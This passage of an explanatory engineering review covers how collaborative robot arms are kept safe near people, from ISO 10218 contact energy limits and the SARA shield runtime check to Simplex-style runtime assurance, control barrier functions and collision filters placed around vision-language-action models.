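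Zanella and colleagues explain how the standards turn experiments on pain into limits of this kind. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. The standard treats the skin and the tissue beneath it as a spring with stiffness k. A spring compressed with force F stores energy F² / (2k), so the maximum force determines the maximum energy.

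A collision does not put all of the robot's energy into this spring. If a robot of effective mass m_R hits a body part of effective mass m_H, the tissue compresses until both move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that common speed is v × m_R / (m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy missing from the motion at that moment is in the tissue:

E_tissue = ½ × (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H) × v²

Setting this equal to F_max² / (2k) gives the highest permitted speed:

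v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1 / m_R + 1 / m_H)

Pain or injury depends on the greatest compression during contact, so the limit is the same whether the robot and the person then bounce apart or move on together.

### Clamped and free contact

If the robot pins a hand against a table, the hand cannot move away, so its tissue has to absorb all of the arm's kinetic energy. The formula represents this with an infinite m_H, and the speeds of 0.48 and 0.23 m/s come from this stricter calculation. A free hand recoils, so with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms it would absorb only about 12% of the Schunk arm's energy, and the same limit of 0.49 joules would allow about 1.37 m/s. SARA shield compares the arm's full energy with the limit even when the hand is free, which is conservative.

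The standards also set different force limits for clamped contact, which they call quasi-static, and free contact, which they call transient. For an impact lasting less than half a second, the permitted force is at least twice the limit for sustained pressure, except on the face, skull and forehead, where the two limits are the same. The permitted speed is proportional to the permitted force, so doubling the force limit also doubles the speed limit.

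The shape of the robot part also matters, because a sharp edge concentrates the same force on a smaller area. The next table lists the energy limits that Thumm and colleagues use for the hand and chest, and the speed each limit would allow at an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms.

| Shape of the robot part | Hand, clamped | Hand, free | Chest, clamped | Chest, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J, 0.48 m/s | 0.49 J, 0.48 m/s | 1.6 J, 0.87 m/s | 1.6 J, 0.87 m/s |
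| Sheet | 0.11 J, 0.23 m/s | 0.9 J, 0.65 m/s | 0.11 J, 0.23 m/s | 0.5 J, 0.48 m/s |
| Wedge | 0.05 J, 0.15 m/s | 2.0 J, 0.97 m/s | 0.05 J, 0.15 m/s | 0.5 J, 0.48 m/s |
| Edge | 0.02 J, 0.10 m/s | 0.375 J, 0.42 m/s | 0.02 J, 0.10 m/s | 0.2 J, 0.31 m/s |

An arm with an edged tool may move at 0.42 m/s if it can only knock a hand aside, but at no more than 0.10 m/s if it could trap the hand. A wedge is allowed to hit a free hand with four times as much energy as a blunt part because the two limits are based on different harms. The limits for blunt parts come from the standard and mark the onset of pain, whereas those for sharp parts come from experiments on skin injury, and Thumm and colleagues assume that human skin behaves like that of animal dew claws. A wedge that stays within its limit might not break the skin but could still hurt. A designer who wants to prevent both pain and injury would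 have to apply whichever limit is lower.

Thumm and colleagues tested whether SARA shield keeps the robot within these limits. They pressed the robot against a force sensor five times for each combination of four shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. In 150 collisions with a pendulum, the measured energy also stayed below the maximum. The team entered the position of the simulated body part by hand, so the tests show that the supervisor can control the robot's energy when it is given the person's position. The tests did not cover the tracking of people or whether the limits prevent injury.

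The supervisor also can limit only the robot's contribution to a collision. SARA shield assumes that people do not actively move into a painful contact. If someone swings a free hand at 2.0 m/s into a motionless 4.26-kilogram robot arm, the hand absorbs about 1 joule by the formula above, which is twice the limit.

### What ISO 10218:2025 took over from ISO/TS 15066

From 2016, the detailed rules for people and robots sharing a space were in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that supplemented ISO 10218. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares that specification with the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, which incorporated most of the specification's requirements into Part 2, on robot applications and cells.

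The separation formula is now in Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard must follow it. The body-region limits are in Annex M, with their values unchanged. Annex M is informative, meaning it only gives guidance, although the binding text on contact refers to it. Annex N, also informative, describes how to measure forces and pressures. Applications that rely on contact limits must include these measurements, and the instruction handbook must state the effective masses, contact areas and limits used. The revision also requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the head or face.

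IBF Solutions lists three permitted types of collaboration: speed and separation monitoring, power and force limiting, and hand-guided control. The revised standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work beside an arm depends on the whole application. For example, an arm with rounded covers may still be dangerous when it carries a knife.

ISO/TS 15066 (*Robots and robotic devices*, 2016) is still in ISO's catalogue, where its status has been "to be revised" since June 2025. Many recent papers still cite it. This makes no difference for the contact limits, since Zanella and colleagues treat the two documents as technically equivalent.

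### Criticisms of the limits

Companies that install robots tend to find the rules too strict. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German system integrators in which 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can do, and they named ISO/TS 15066 most often. Researchers complain instead that some rules are too strict in one situation and too lax in another.

The simplified mass model is an example. The standard estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its payload. For a Franka Panda arm without a tool, this gives a constant 5.5 kilograms. The real value depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the impact:

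m_u = 1 / (uᵀ Λ⁻¹ u)

In this formula, u is the direction of contact, and the matrix Λ⁻¹ describes how readily the contact point accelerates in each direction when pushed. Zanella and colleagues calculated both versions across the Panda's workspace. The constant value reduced the permitted speed to between 56% and 90% of the average obtained with the real value, depending on the body region, so it usually slows the robot. In postures where the real mass is higher than the estimate, however, the arm can hit harder than predicted.

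Replacing the estimate creates another difficulty, because a supervisor can rarely predict the exact direction of a collision. SARA shield avoids needing the direction by adding up the kinetic energy of every joint motion that can contribute to a hit by a given part of the arm. This requires an accurate model of the robot.

Thumm and colleagues also object to the reduced-speed mode in the final draft of the revised standard, which they describe as treating any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. At that speed, their arm, with an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms, has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy. This is well within the limit for a hand, but above the 0.11-joule limit for a face and almost seven times the limit for an edge that clamps a body part. An arm with an effective mass above about 16 kilograms would exceed the hand limit too. Hartmann and colleagues list reduced speed simply as a safety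 function with a maximum of 0.25 m/s. This cap is useful, but it can't guarantee harmless contact for every robot and tool.

Sharp edges are a more serious gap. In the clamped-contact experiments that Thumm and colleagues cite, the standard's limits were too high to prevent skin damage from sharp or edged parts. With free contact, critical skin injuries occurred only at 5 to 20 times the impact speed. Zanella and colleagues explain that a single force value cannot cover every tool because the tabulated forces assume a contact area of up to one square centimetre, and for a given pressure limit the permitted speed is proportional to the area. The 2025 standard calls for rounded edges, larger contact surfaces and soft materials, which work for a gripper but not for a fork that the robot has just picked up.

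The standard lowers the permitted force for a clamped body part but still calculates the collision as if the part could recoil. Zanella and colleagues found that this may underestimate the risk, especially for the neck, arms and hands. The limits are for collisions, and standards barely cover prolonged contact, such as when a robot guides someone by the arm. The pain measurements came from healthy adults, so the results may not apply to children or frail people.

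### What the supervisor needs to know

None of these formulas contains a term for intent. The quantities that they do contain differ in how much the supervisor has to know about the person:

| Quantity | Where it comes from | Does it depend on locating the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Camera, laser scanner or radar | Yes |
| Human speed | Usually a fixed value from a standard | No |
| Reaction time and braking | Tests of the robot and its sensors | No |
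| Margin | Known errors of the sensors | It depends on how accurately they locate the person |
| Effective mass | Joint angles, payload and a model of the arm | Only for the direction of contact |
| Energy or force limit | Body part and shape of the tool | Yes, for the body part |
| Clamped or free contact | Positions of the robot, person and furniture | Yes |

A misread gesture changes none of these values.

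Recognised intent could still affect which rule the supervisor enforces. A handshake necessarily breaks the separation rule, so a designer might switch that rule off whenever the recogniser reports a handshake. A misread gesture would then remove the protection just as the robot reaches out. SARA shield doesn't need to switch rules this way. It accepts a motion if contact is impossible or if any possible contact would stay within the energy limits, whether or not the person wants to be touched.

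Losing track of the person's position reduces the permitted speed much more. Zanella and colleagues calculate that a Panda could hit a free hand at 2.2 m/s on average without exceeding the limits, if the supervisor can determine the body part, the effective mass and that nothing can trap the hand. Without that information, it has to assume that the arm will clamp a face, and the permitted speed drops to 0.10 m/s. A robot with no sharp parts can be safe at this very low speed without a camera.

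A wrong position is worse than a missing one, because it does not trigger the supervisor to slow the arm. If a hand in the worked example is 0.7 metres from the arm but the camera reports 1 metre, the supervisor would permit 0.56 m/s when the safe limit is 0.25 m/s. The 30-centimetre error is larger than the entire margin.

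## How does the supervisor check a motion before it happens?

The limits on distance and contact energy determine how fast the arm may move at a given moment. An arm needs time to brake, so the supervisor has to act before the arm breaks a limit. Before each small step, it has to check that the arm could still stop safely after taking it. Engineers developed this check for factories and aircraft before anyone applied it to robots that work beside people.

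### A simple controller behind a complex one

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes Simplex, which lets a plant run new, untrusted software while a trusted controller stands ready to take over. Sha and colleagues designed it for factories where people were afraid to update the control software. In one of their examples, a research department found a way to improve a plant's yield, but the line manager refused it because the last change to the code had halted production. To demonstrate Simplex, they had a computer balance an upright pendulum and let the audience put any bug they liked into the control program while it ran. According to Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve the balancing but never make it worse.

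The arrangement has three parts, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes as a high-performance controller with no guarantees, a high-assurance controller that keeps the system safe but may perform less well, and a decision module that switches between the two. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. In a robot that acts on gestures, the intent recogniser, planner and learned skills correspond to the learner driver, and the failsafe manoeuvre corresponds to the instructor's brake.

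The decision module can be much simpler than the software it checks. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains this with a program that sorts a list. A fast sorting program may be too complicated to prove correct, but one pass through its output can confirm that the items are in order. If they are not, or if the program takes too long, a slower program that has been proven correct sorts the list instead.

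Commands to a physical machine are harder to check, because often nobody can determine whether a command is the right one. Sha proposes running the command anyway, as long as the machine will still be recoverable afterwards. A robot's supervisor can likewise check whether the arm will still be able to stop, even though it can't determine whether the diner wanted the plate.

### Could the robot still stop?

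In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16. The aircraft dived more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce runtime assurance, its general name for systems that override unsafe commands from a person or a program.

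A state is safe only if nothing has gone wrong yet and the system can still keep things from going wrong later. A car heading towards a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it is not safe because it cannot stop in time. An arm that brakes at 2.5 m/s² and is 5 centimetres from a fixed obstacle is safe only if it moves towards the obstacle no faster than 0.5 m/s.

The supervisor can calculate every safe state in advance, but this quickly becomes impractical for a machine with many joints. Alternatively, it can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the machine's current state and check that it ends somewhere safe. The second method suits an arm near people because the scene keeps changing, but it relies on an accurate forecast of the manoeuvre, and forecasts get less accurate the longer the manoeuvre lasts. Hobbs and colleagues also cover supervisors that correct a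 command instead of replacing it.

The original Simplex required engineers to prove beforehand that the backup controller was safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed this requirement. Its backup controller may be unproven or even wrong. The controller proposes a complete sequence of commands meant to end in a safe condition, and the decision module checks the sequence while the machine is running. The module stores the last sequence that passed. If the next one fails, or checking takes too long, the machine follows the stored one.

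### How SARA shield checks one step

SARA shield does much the same for robot arms. Pereira and Althoff had already checked a simulated arm's path against everything a nearby person could do in *Safety Control of Robots under Computed Torque Control Using Reachable Sets*. Beckert, Pereira and Althoff later did this on a real arm in *Online verification of multiple safety criteria for a robot trajectory*. Thumm and Althoff introduced the shield in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022). In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error and may try almost any movement, so it needs a check that does not depend on the program choosing safe movements. The 2022 version ran only in simulation and had to stop the arm before any contact. Thumm and colleagues then added energy limits that allow contact.

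The procedure, slightly simplified, is:

```
stored = stand still
repeat in every control cycle:
    step      = next piece of the planned motion
    brake     = braking manoeuvre from the end of step to standstill
    candidate = step, then brake
    passed    = true
    for each short time interval in candidate:
        for each robot link and each human body part:
            if they could touch
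               and the link could exceed the energy limit:
                passed = false
    if passed:
        stored = candidate
    carry out the next piece of stored
```

In the last line, the next piece is the planned step if the candidate passed. If it failed, the next piece comes from the braking manoeuvre of the last candidate that passed. The pseudocode leaves out the time the check takes. In practice, the arm carries out one piece while the supervisor checks the next.

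While braking, the arm stays on its planned path, so it can easily resume the movement. Thumm and Althoff plan ordinary movements with low limits on acceleration and on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. For braking, they raise these limits to the maximum the manufacturer allows.

To find out whether the arm and a person could touch, the supervisor calculates a reachable set for each link and each body part, meaning all the positions it could occupy during the interval. It represents these sets as capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, because a computer can test two capsules for overlap very quickly. In the version by Beckert and colleagues, a capsule around a forearm starts with a radius r_0 of 10 centimetres and grows at the highest speed v_h that the person is assumed to reach:

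r(t) = r_0 + v_h × t

At 1.6 m/s, the radius is 42 centimetres after 0.2 seconds. Thumm and colleagues enlarge the set further to allow for measurement error and for movement during the sensor's delay.

The robot's own capsules need a margin too, because a point on an arm moves in a curve. If the point's acceleration never exceeds α during a time T, it strays from the straight line between its start and end points by at most α × T² / 8. With α = 2.5 m/s² and T = 0.2 seconds, that is 1.25 centimetres. All these sets are deliberately too large, so the robot can stop when it didn't need to, but the check cannot miss a possible contact as long as the assumptions hold.

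Where two sets overlap, the supervisor must determine whether the arm could clamp the body part or only knock it aside, because the two cases have different energy limits. Thumm and colleagues treat clamping as possible if the body part could touch both the arm and a fixed object such as a table, or two links of the arm at once. They rule it out if the gap is wider than the body part, or if every relevant point on the link is moving away from the surface. They check every relevant point, not just the nearest, because one end of a turning link can approach the table while the other moves away. If both of a person's hands could end up between the arm and the table, the supervisor adds their thicknesses together and applies the lower of their energy limits.

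The supervisor rejects a whole candidate motion if any interval of it is unsafe, so it has to check often, on short steps. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024), a set of simulated tasks for training robots, gives the example of a learned action that lasts 200 milliseconds and a shield that runs 25 times during it. If the shield checked only once per action, it would have to allow for 32 centimetres of human movement before braking began. With 8-millisecond steps, it has to allow for just over one centimetre.

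### Three control cycles as a person reaches in

Suppose an arm moves towards someone's hand at 0.5 m/s and brakes at 2.5 m/s², so it needs 0.2 seconds and 5 centimetres to stop. A control cycle lasts 10 milliseconds, the hand can move at up to 1.6 m/s, and an allowance of 2 centimetres covers measurement error and delay. To begin with, the supervisor forbids all contact with the moving arm.

A candidate is one step and the braking manoeuvre, and lasts 0.21 seconds. In that time the arm covers 5.5 centimetres and the hand could cover 33.6. With the allowance added, the candidate passes only if the measured gap is at least 41.1 centimetres. The person now reaches in at the full 1.6 m/s.

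| Cycle | Measured gap | Gap needed | Result | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0 cm | 41.1 cm | Pass | Takes the planned step |
| 2 | 40.9 cm | 41.1 cm | Fail | Begins the braking manoeuvre stored in cycle 1 |
| 3 | 38.8 cm | 41.1 cm | Fail | Continues the same braking manoeuvre |

In cycle 2 the new candidate fails the check by 2 millimetres. The stored manoeuvre is still safe, because braking immediately requires only 39 centimetres. If the hand keeps approaching, the arm stops with a measured gap of 3.9 centimetres before the person touches it. If the hand draws back, a later candidate passes and the arm speeds up again.

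Near the limit, the result can alternate quickly between pass and fail. Beckert and colleagues saw this on their real arm, where it slowed the arm just enough to keep the two sets apart. The arm did not judder because the planner limited its jerk.

The arm can come much closer with the energy test. With an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms, it may make blunt contact with a hand at up to 0.48 m/s, so it barely has to slow down, and the check would not fail until the measured gap was about 6 centimetres. If the person's face were in the way, the limit would be only 0.23 m/s, and the arm would have to start slowing at about 26 centimetres. An earlier contact mode, in *Human-Robot Gym*, slowed the arm to 5 millimetres per second before any contact, about a hundredth of the speed the energy limit allows for the hand.

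### Why the robot stays safe

The safety argument is a proof by induction. If the stored plan is safe at the start of a cycle, there are two possible outcomes. A new candidate that passes the check is safe and becomes the stored plan. If the candidate fails, the robot continues with the old plan, the rest of which is also safe. Either way, the robot enters the next cycle with a safe plan. It started at standstill, which counts as safe, so it has a safe plan in every cycle. Every plan ends at standstill, so if no new candidate passes, the robot finishes its stored plan and stays stopped.

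The proof holds regardless of where the planned motion came from. Mehmood and colleagues prove their version for any output of the complex controller and the backup controller. For a robot that acts on gestures, the proof therefore does not depend on the recogniser's error rate, so a robot that misread every gesture would be useless but no less safe.

A supervisor that rejected every candidate would satisfy the same proof, but its robot would never move. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove separately that a supervisor will never interfere under three conditions: the complex controller issues only commands from which the machine can recover, the backup controller finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the check accepts every safe sequence. SARA shield does not meet the last two. Its reachable sets are larger than necessary, and its only backup is to brake along the planned path,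 so it will sometimes stop an arm that could have safely moved aside.

### What happens when a premise is false

The proof depends on several premises about the real robot and the real person, and the check itself cannot detect most violations of them.

The robot has to start in a safe state. If someone switches the supervisor on while the arm is already moving towards a nearby person, there may be no safe braking manoeuvre left to store, so every candidate fails and the robot has no fallback. Starting from standstill avoids this, including when the supervisor's software restarts after a crash.

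The supervisor needs known limits on the error and delay in the person's measured position. If the error exceeds its limit, the real hand may be outside its capsule, and the check could then pass a motion that it should have rejected. Beckert and colleagues tracked people with motion-capture cameras and reflective markers, and put the delay at 5 milliseconds. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels 0.8 centimetres in that time, but would travel 16 centimetres if a slower camera had a delay of 100 milliseconds. Thumm and colleagues also used motion capture. They write that laser scanners or depth cameras would work too, but the limits on error and delay would have to be established for each.

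The check is reliable only if people move no faster than the supervisor assumes. If the hand in the worked example moved at 2.0 m/s, it could travel 8.4 centimetres further during a candidate motion than the supervisor allows for, and could reach the arm before the arm stopped. In tests by Beckert and colleagues, when people moved faster than 1.6 m/s, it was no longer clear that the arm had fully stopped before they could reach it. Requiring a full stop for every movement a person could physically make was impractical, because people had to stand two to three metres away for the arm to work freely. The researchers settled on two rules. The arm must stop in time for anyone moving at up to 1.6 m/s, and for anyone faster it must at least slow to a set speed, such as 0.25 m/s, before contact. Some newer designs replace the assumed human speed with learned predictions of how people move.

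The arm must follow its commanded path closely, including while it brakes. If a heavy load reduced the deceleration in the example from 2.5 to 2.0 m/s², the arm would travel 1.25 centimetres further and take 0.05 seconds longer to stop. The hand could move 8 centimetres in that extra time and reach the arm while it was still moving. Thumm and Althoff assumed that the arm follows its path exactly, but the later version allows for a bounded deviation.

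The check assumes that the robot is safe once it has stopped. This is reasonable for an arm bolted to a table but not for a walking humanoid, and Thumm and colleagues leave humanoids to future work. Even a fixed arm may keep pressing on someone's hand if it stops with the hand pinned against the table. SARA shield limits the first impact, but a separate reaction has to relieve the sustained pressure. In the experiments, a force sensor on the end of the arm triggered this reaction within 100 milliseconds.

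The energy test also counts only the robot's speed, so the proof does not cover people who drive themselves into a harmful contact.

To distinguish clamped from free contact, the supervisor needs a map of everything a person could be trapped against. If somebody pushes a trolley up to the table and the trolley isn't on the map, the supervisor may classify a clamping contact as a free one. For contact between a wedge-shaped tool and a hand, it would then apply an energy limit of 2.0 joules instead of 0.05, which is 40 times too high.

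Finally, the supervisor has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module execute in every control cycle, and that an operating system fault can crash them. A late result is easier to handle than a crash. Pereira and Althoff treat a check that overruns its time as failed, so the arm follows the last path that passed.

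### What the experiments tested

Thumm and colleagues first measured how much work the arm could get done near people. They recorded six participants in the robot's workspace, each doing five tasks, such as building a tower of blocks, solving a puzzle and driving in screws, for three minutes per task. The real robot stood still during these 30 recordings. The researchers then simulated an arm doing pick-and-place work among the recorded people under different safety methods. They defined efficiency as the share of its path that the arm completed, compared with an arm that had no safety check.

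| Method | Efficiency with a blunt tool | Provably safe under the paper's assumptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Always stay below 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Dynamic separation monitoring, which stops at the last possible moment | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by the arm's effective mass, assuming people stand still | 83.4% | No |
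| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamped | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

The fixed zone did so badly because the tasks kept people inside it nearly all the time. It would lose much less in a cell that people enter only occasionally. The fairest comparison for SARA shield is with dynamic separation monitoring, which uses the same kind of prediction. Most of the improvement, from 59.2% to 82.3%, came from allowing gentle contact, and the rest from distinguishing clamped from free contact. The two methods do not offer the same protection, because SARA shield accepts touches below the limits. The efficiency figures do not show how many of these touches there would be.

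Efficiency also varied between trials, with a standard deviation of 19.7 percentage points for dynamic separation monitoring and 6.3 for SARA shield. The statistical tests strongly favour SARA shield, but they treat the 30 trials as independent although they came from only six people. The check took an average of 0.41 milliseconds on a laptop processor.

People might behave differently beside a real moving arm, so the researchers repeated the tasks with a person working next to a Schunk arm. The supervisor ran about once every 6 milliseconds. SARA shield achieved 93.7% and dynamic separation monitoring 55.9%, close to the simulated results. The researchers tested the unprotected arm only in simulation, because running it beside a person would have been dangerous.

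The real arm stayed within its limits in every force and pendulum test, but the pendulum test is weaker evidence than that result suggests. Thumm and colleagues inferred the arm's energy from how high the pendulum swung, which assumes that the collision lost no energy. At higher speeds the pendulum received much less energy than the limit allowed, and they acknowledge that the assumption may be wrong. If the collision did lose energy, the arm may have had more than the pendulum received. This matters less for injury, which depends on the energy that reaches the body.

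| Test | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 30 efficiency trials | Recorded movements of six people | Simulated |
| Live efficiency test | Real, tracked by motion capture | Real, compared with a simulated arm without protection |
| Clamped contact | Force sensor, with the body part's position entered by hand | Real |
| Free contact | Pendulum standing in for a body part | Real |

None of these tests both tracked a person and measured an impact, so they would not have revealed a tracking error that made the robot hit someone too hard.

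## Should the supervisor stop the robot, slow it or steer it away?

When a planned motion fails the check, SARA shield slows the arm along the path it was already following. A supervisor could instead stop the robot at once or steer it around the person.

Stopping the robot needs the least sensor information, because the supervisor can order a stop even after losing track of the person, but it also loses the most working time. Slowing the robot on the same path loses less time, and the planner has normally already checked that path for tables and shelves. People can also see where the arm is heading. But if somebody stays in the way, the arm has to wait until they leave. Steering gets the arm past them, although the new path may lead into a shelf or towards a second person.

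Industrial systems often slow the arm in steps. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) describes the common arrangement, in which the safety system multiplies the robot's normal speed by a factor between 0 and 1 that drops when a person enters certain zones. This lengthens the robot's work cycle if people often come close. Faroni and colleagues didn't change the safety system. They trained a neural network to predict how much the safety system would slow each available task, given where the robot and the person were and where each was going. The robot then chose the task with the smallest predicted slowdown, which shortened its cycles in a packing job. A wrong prediction can only waste time, because the safety system still sets the speed.

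### Changing a command as little as possible

A control barrier function gives the supervisor a rule for correcting a command. The function, written h, is calculated from the state of the robot and the person. It is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The supervisor accepts only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γ × h

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the limit it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one. This works only if some command that the robot can carry out satisfies the condition in every safe state.

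Suppose a gripper moves straight towards a hand that is holding still, and has to stay at least 0.1 metres away. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.1. The gripper approaches at speed u, so h falls at the rate u, and the condition becomes

u ≤ γ × (d − 0.1)

The planner asks for 0.5 m/s. The supervisor picks the permitted speed closest to that, which is the smaller of 0.5 and γ × (d − 0.1). With γ = 2 per second, the results are:

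| Distance to the hand | h | Highest permitted speed | Speed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 0.40 | 0.80 m/s | 0.50 m/s, unchanged |
| 0.35 m | 0.25 | 0.50 m/s | 0.50 m/s, unchanged |
| 0.30 m | 0.20 | 0.40 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0.10 | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the hand moves towards the gripper at 0.6 m/s, the gripper's speed limit falls by the same amount. At a distance of 0.30 metres, the limit is then −0.2 m/s, so the gripper has to back away. If the hand moves at 1.6 m/s, the gripper would have to retreat at 1.2 m/s immediately, which no arm can do while moving forward at 0.5 m/s.

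Even when the hand is still, this rule works only if the arm can brake hard enough. The gripper decelerates at γ × u, which is 1 m/s² when the correction begins. With γ = 10, the correction would begin only 5 centimetres from the limit and require 5 m/s², twice what the arm in the earlier examples can manage. The designer therefore has to choose γ to suit the brakes or include the braking distance in h.

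A gripper moving along a line can only slow down or retreat, but one moving in a plane can also go around the hand. Suppose the planned velocity is 0.4 m/s towards the hand and 0.3 m/s sideways, and the limit on the approach speed is 0.2 m/s. Slowing the gripper along its planned path halves both components and leaves a speed of 0.25 m/s. The smallest correction reduces only the approach speed, which leaves an overall speed of 0.36 m/s and bends the path around the hand.

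A real arm needs one such condition for each pair of points on the robot and the person. A solver then finds the command that satisfies all the conditions while staying as close as possible to the planned one. This type of problem is called a quadratic program.

### A UR10e that predicts the closest approach

Parma and colleagues built the braking distance into h. Their function is

h = d_min − C

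where d_min is the smallest distance that would occur if the arm began an emergency stop now, and C is the margin. The values are those of the earlier example for this arm: a margin of 0.25 metres, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and braking at 2.5 m/s². The standard speed formula assumes that the person walks towards the arm throughout. Parma and colleagues instead use the person's measured velocity and assume that their measured acceleration stays constant during the stop. The distance is then smallest at the start, at the end, or at a moment when the arm and the person are moving at the same velocity along the line between them.

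An arm approaching a person at 0.5 m/s from 1 metre away would stop within 0.35 seconds and 12.5 centimetres. If the person walks towards it at a steady 1.6 m/s, d_min is 0.315 metres and h is only 0.065. If the person is slowing down from that speed at 4 m/s², h rises to 0.31, so the arm can keep moving as the person walks up and stops.

The weakness is that the person could start moving towards the arm faster than they are now. At 0.45 metres from someone standing still, h is 0.075 and the arm may still approach at 0.5 m/s, whereas the standard formula permits no approach at that distance. If the person then reached out at 2 m/s, their hand would meet the moving arm in less than 0.2 seconds. The paper relies on the margin C to allow for such changes.

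Parma and colleagues put this function into two controllers. The free-path controller, which they call Method I, changes the arm's planned acceleration as little as possible and lets the arm stray from its path as far as necessary. The path-keeping controller, Method II, penalises and limits deviations, and can also slow the arm along its path. They compared both with a standard module that only adjusts speed. Each controller ran for 15,000 simulated seconds of pick-and-place work among the same recorded human movements.

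| | Standard speed module | Free-path controller | Path-keeping controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Waypoints reached | 100% | 62.91% | 92.91% |
| Average share of planned speed | 0.15 | not applicable | 0.81 |
| Mean path error, simulation | none allowed | 3.84 cm | 1.42 cm |
| Mean path error, real arm | none allowed | 2.32 cm | 1.13 cm |

The standard module took about six minutes per lap, compared with 15 seconds for the free-path controller and 19 seconds for the path-keeping controller. But the free-path controller swung into the operator's workspace and missed more than a third of its waypoints, so many of its 994 laps would not have moved the goods. The path-keeping controller reduced the mean error by 63% in simulation and by about 51% on the real arm.

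The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from steering. The standard module used a fixed human approach speed of 1.6 m/s, while both new controllers used measured motion, so two things changed at once. The path-keeping controller also completed 19 times as many laps as the module, although its average speed factor was only about five times as high, and the paper does not explain the difference. The paper gives an oddly large permitted deviation of at least 4.43 radians per joint, or about 254 degrees. Unless that is a misprint, it was mainly the penalty on straying that kept the arm near its path.

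The results table omits safety violations, although Parma and colleagues tuned their controllers partly to minimise them. A plot from a test with the real arm shows that it was sometimes still moving towards the person when h was negative. They call this state potentially hazardous and explain that h fell too fast for the arm to reverse in time. They suggest a larger C, but do not report how often the state occurred or how long it lasted. This behaviour is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the framework "mathematically guarantees safety".

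For a fixed arm, the most promising combination is to slow down first and steer only a little. There is much better evidence that this combination is productive than that it is safe.

### Filters around vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is trained to turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. Retraining one to avoid obstacles is expensive and doesn't guarantee that it will avoid them in a new room. Several groups have instead placed a barrier filter between the model and the arm to correct the model's commands. The three filters described here were all used with π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model.

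*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter called AEGIS. A vision-language model identifies the one object in the scene that the arm is most likely to hit. A detector locates that object, and the filter encloses it in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and the gripper in another. The gap between the two ellipsoids is h. The correction takes about a third of a millisecond.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, their set of 1,600 simulated attempts at household tasks with obstacles near the target or in the way. With full control of the gripper's position and rotation, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free attempts from 17.1% to 68.9%. When the gripper could not rotate, the share rose from 18.7% to 77.9%. Task success with full control also rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm knocked things onto its target less often. Their proof rules out collisions between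 the gripper and the obstacle, but only if AEGIS has identified the right object and enclosed it completely. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, and some to the forearm, which AEGIS does not protect.

The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends the protection to the wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks the obstacle as it moves. In simulation, averaged over six patterns of motion, including a stationary one, collisions fell from 65.62% to 27.27% of attempts, compared with 35.74% for AEGIS. These figures include any push of more than a millimetre. When only recorded contacts between robot and obstacle were counted, the rate fell from 53.85% to 13.17%.

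The moving obstacles travelled at 5 centimetres a second, a fortieth of the speed that ISO 13855 prescribes for a reaching hand. The filter updates the obstacle's position every quarter of a second, and a hand at the ISO speed would cover half a metre between updates. In six of 624 attempts, the filter protected the wrong object because the vision-language model's description led the detector to it.

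*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) avoids obstacles without having to name them. It uses depth sensors to map all occupied space, then solves Poisson's equation over the free space, with the value fixed at zero on every surface. The solution is positive in free space and falls smoothly to zero at obstacles, so it can serve as h for the whole scene. The filter checks h at points across the whole arm and whatever the gripper is holding. A grid with 3-centimetre cells covers the workspace and a 1-centimetre grid covers the area around the task, because a fine grid everywhere would take too long to solve.

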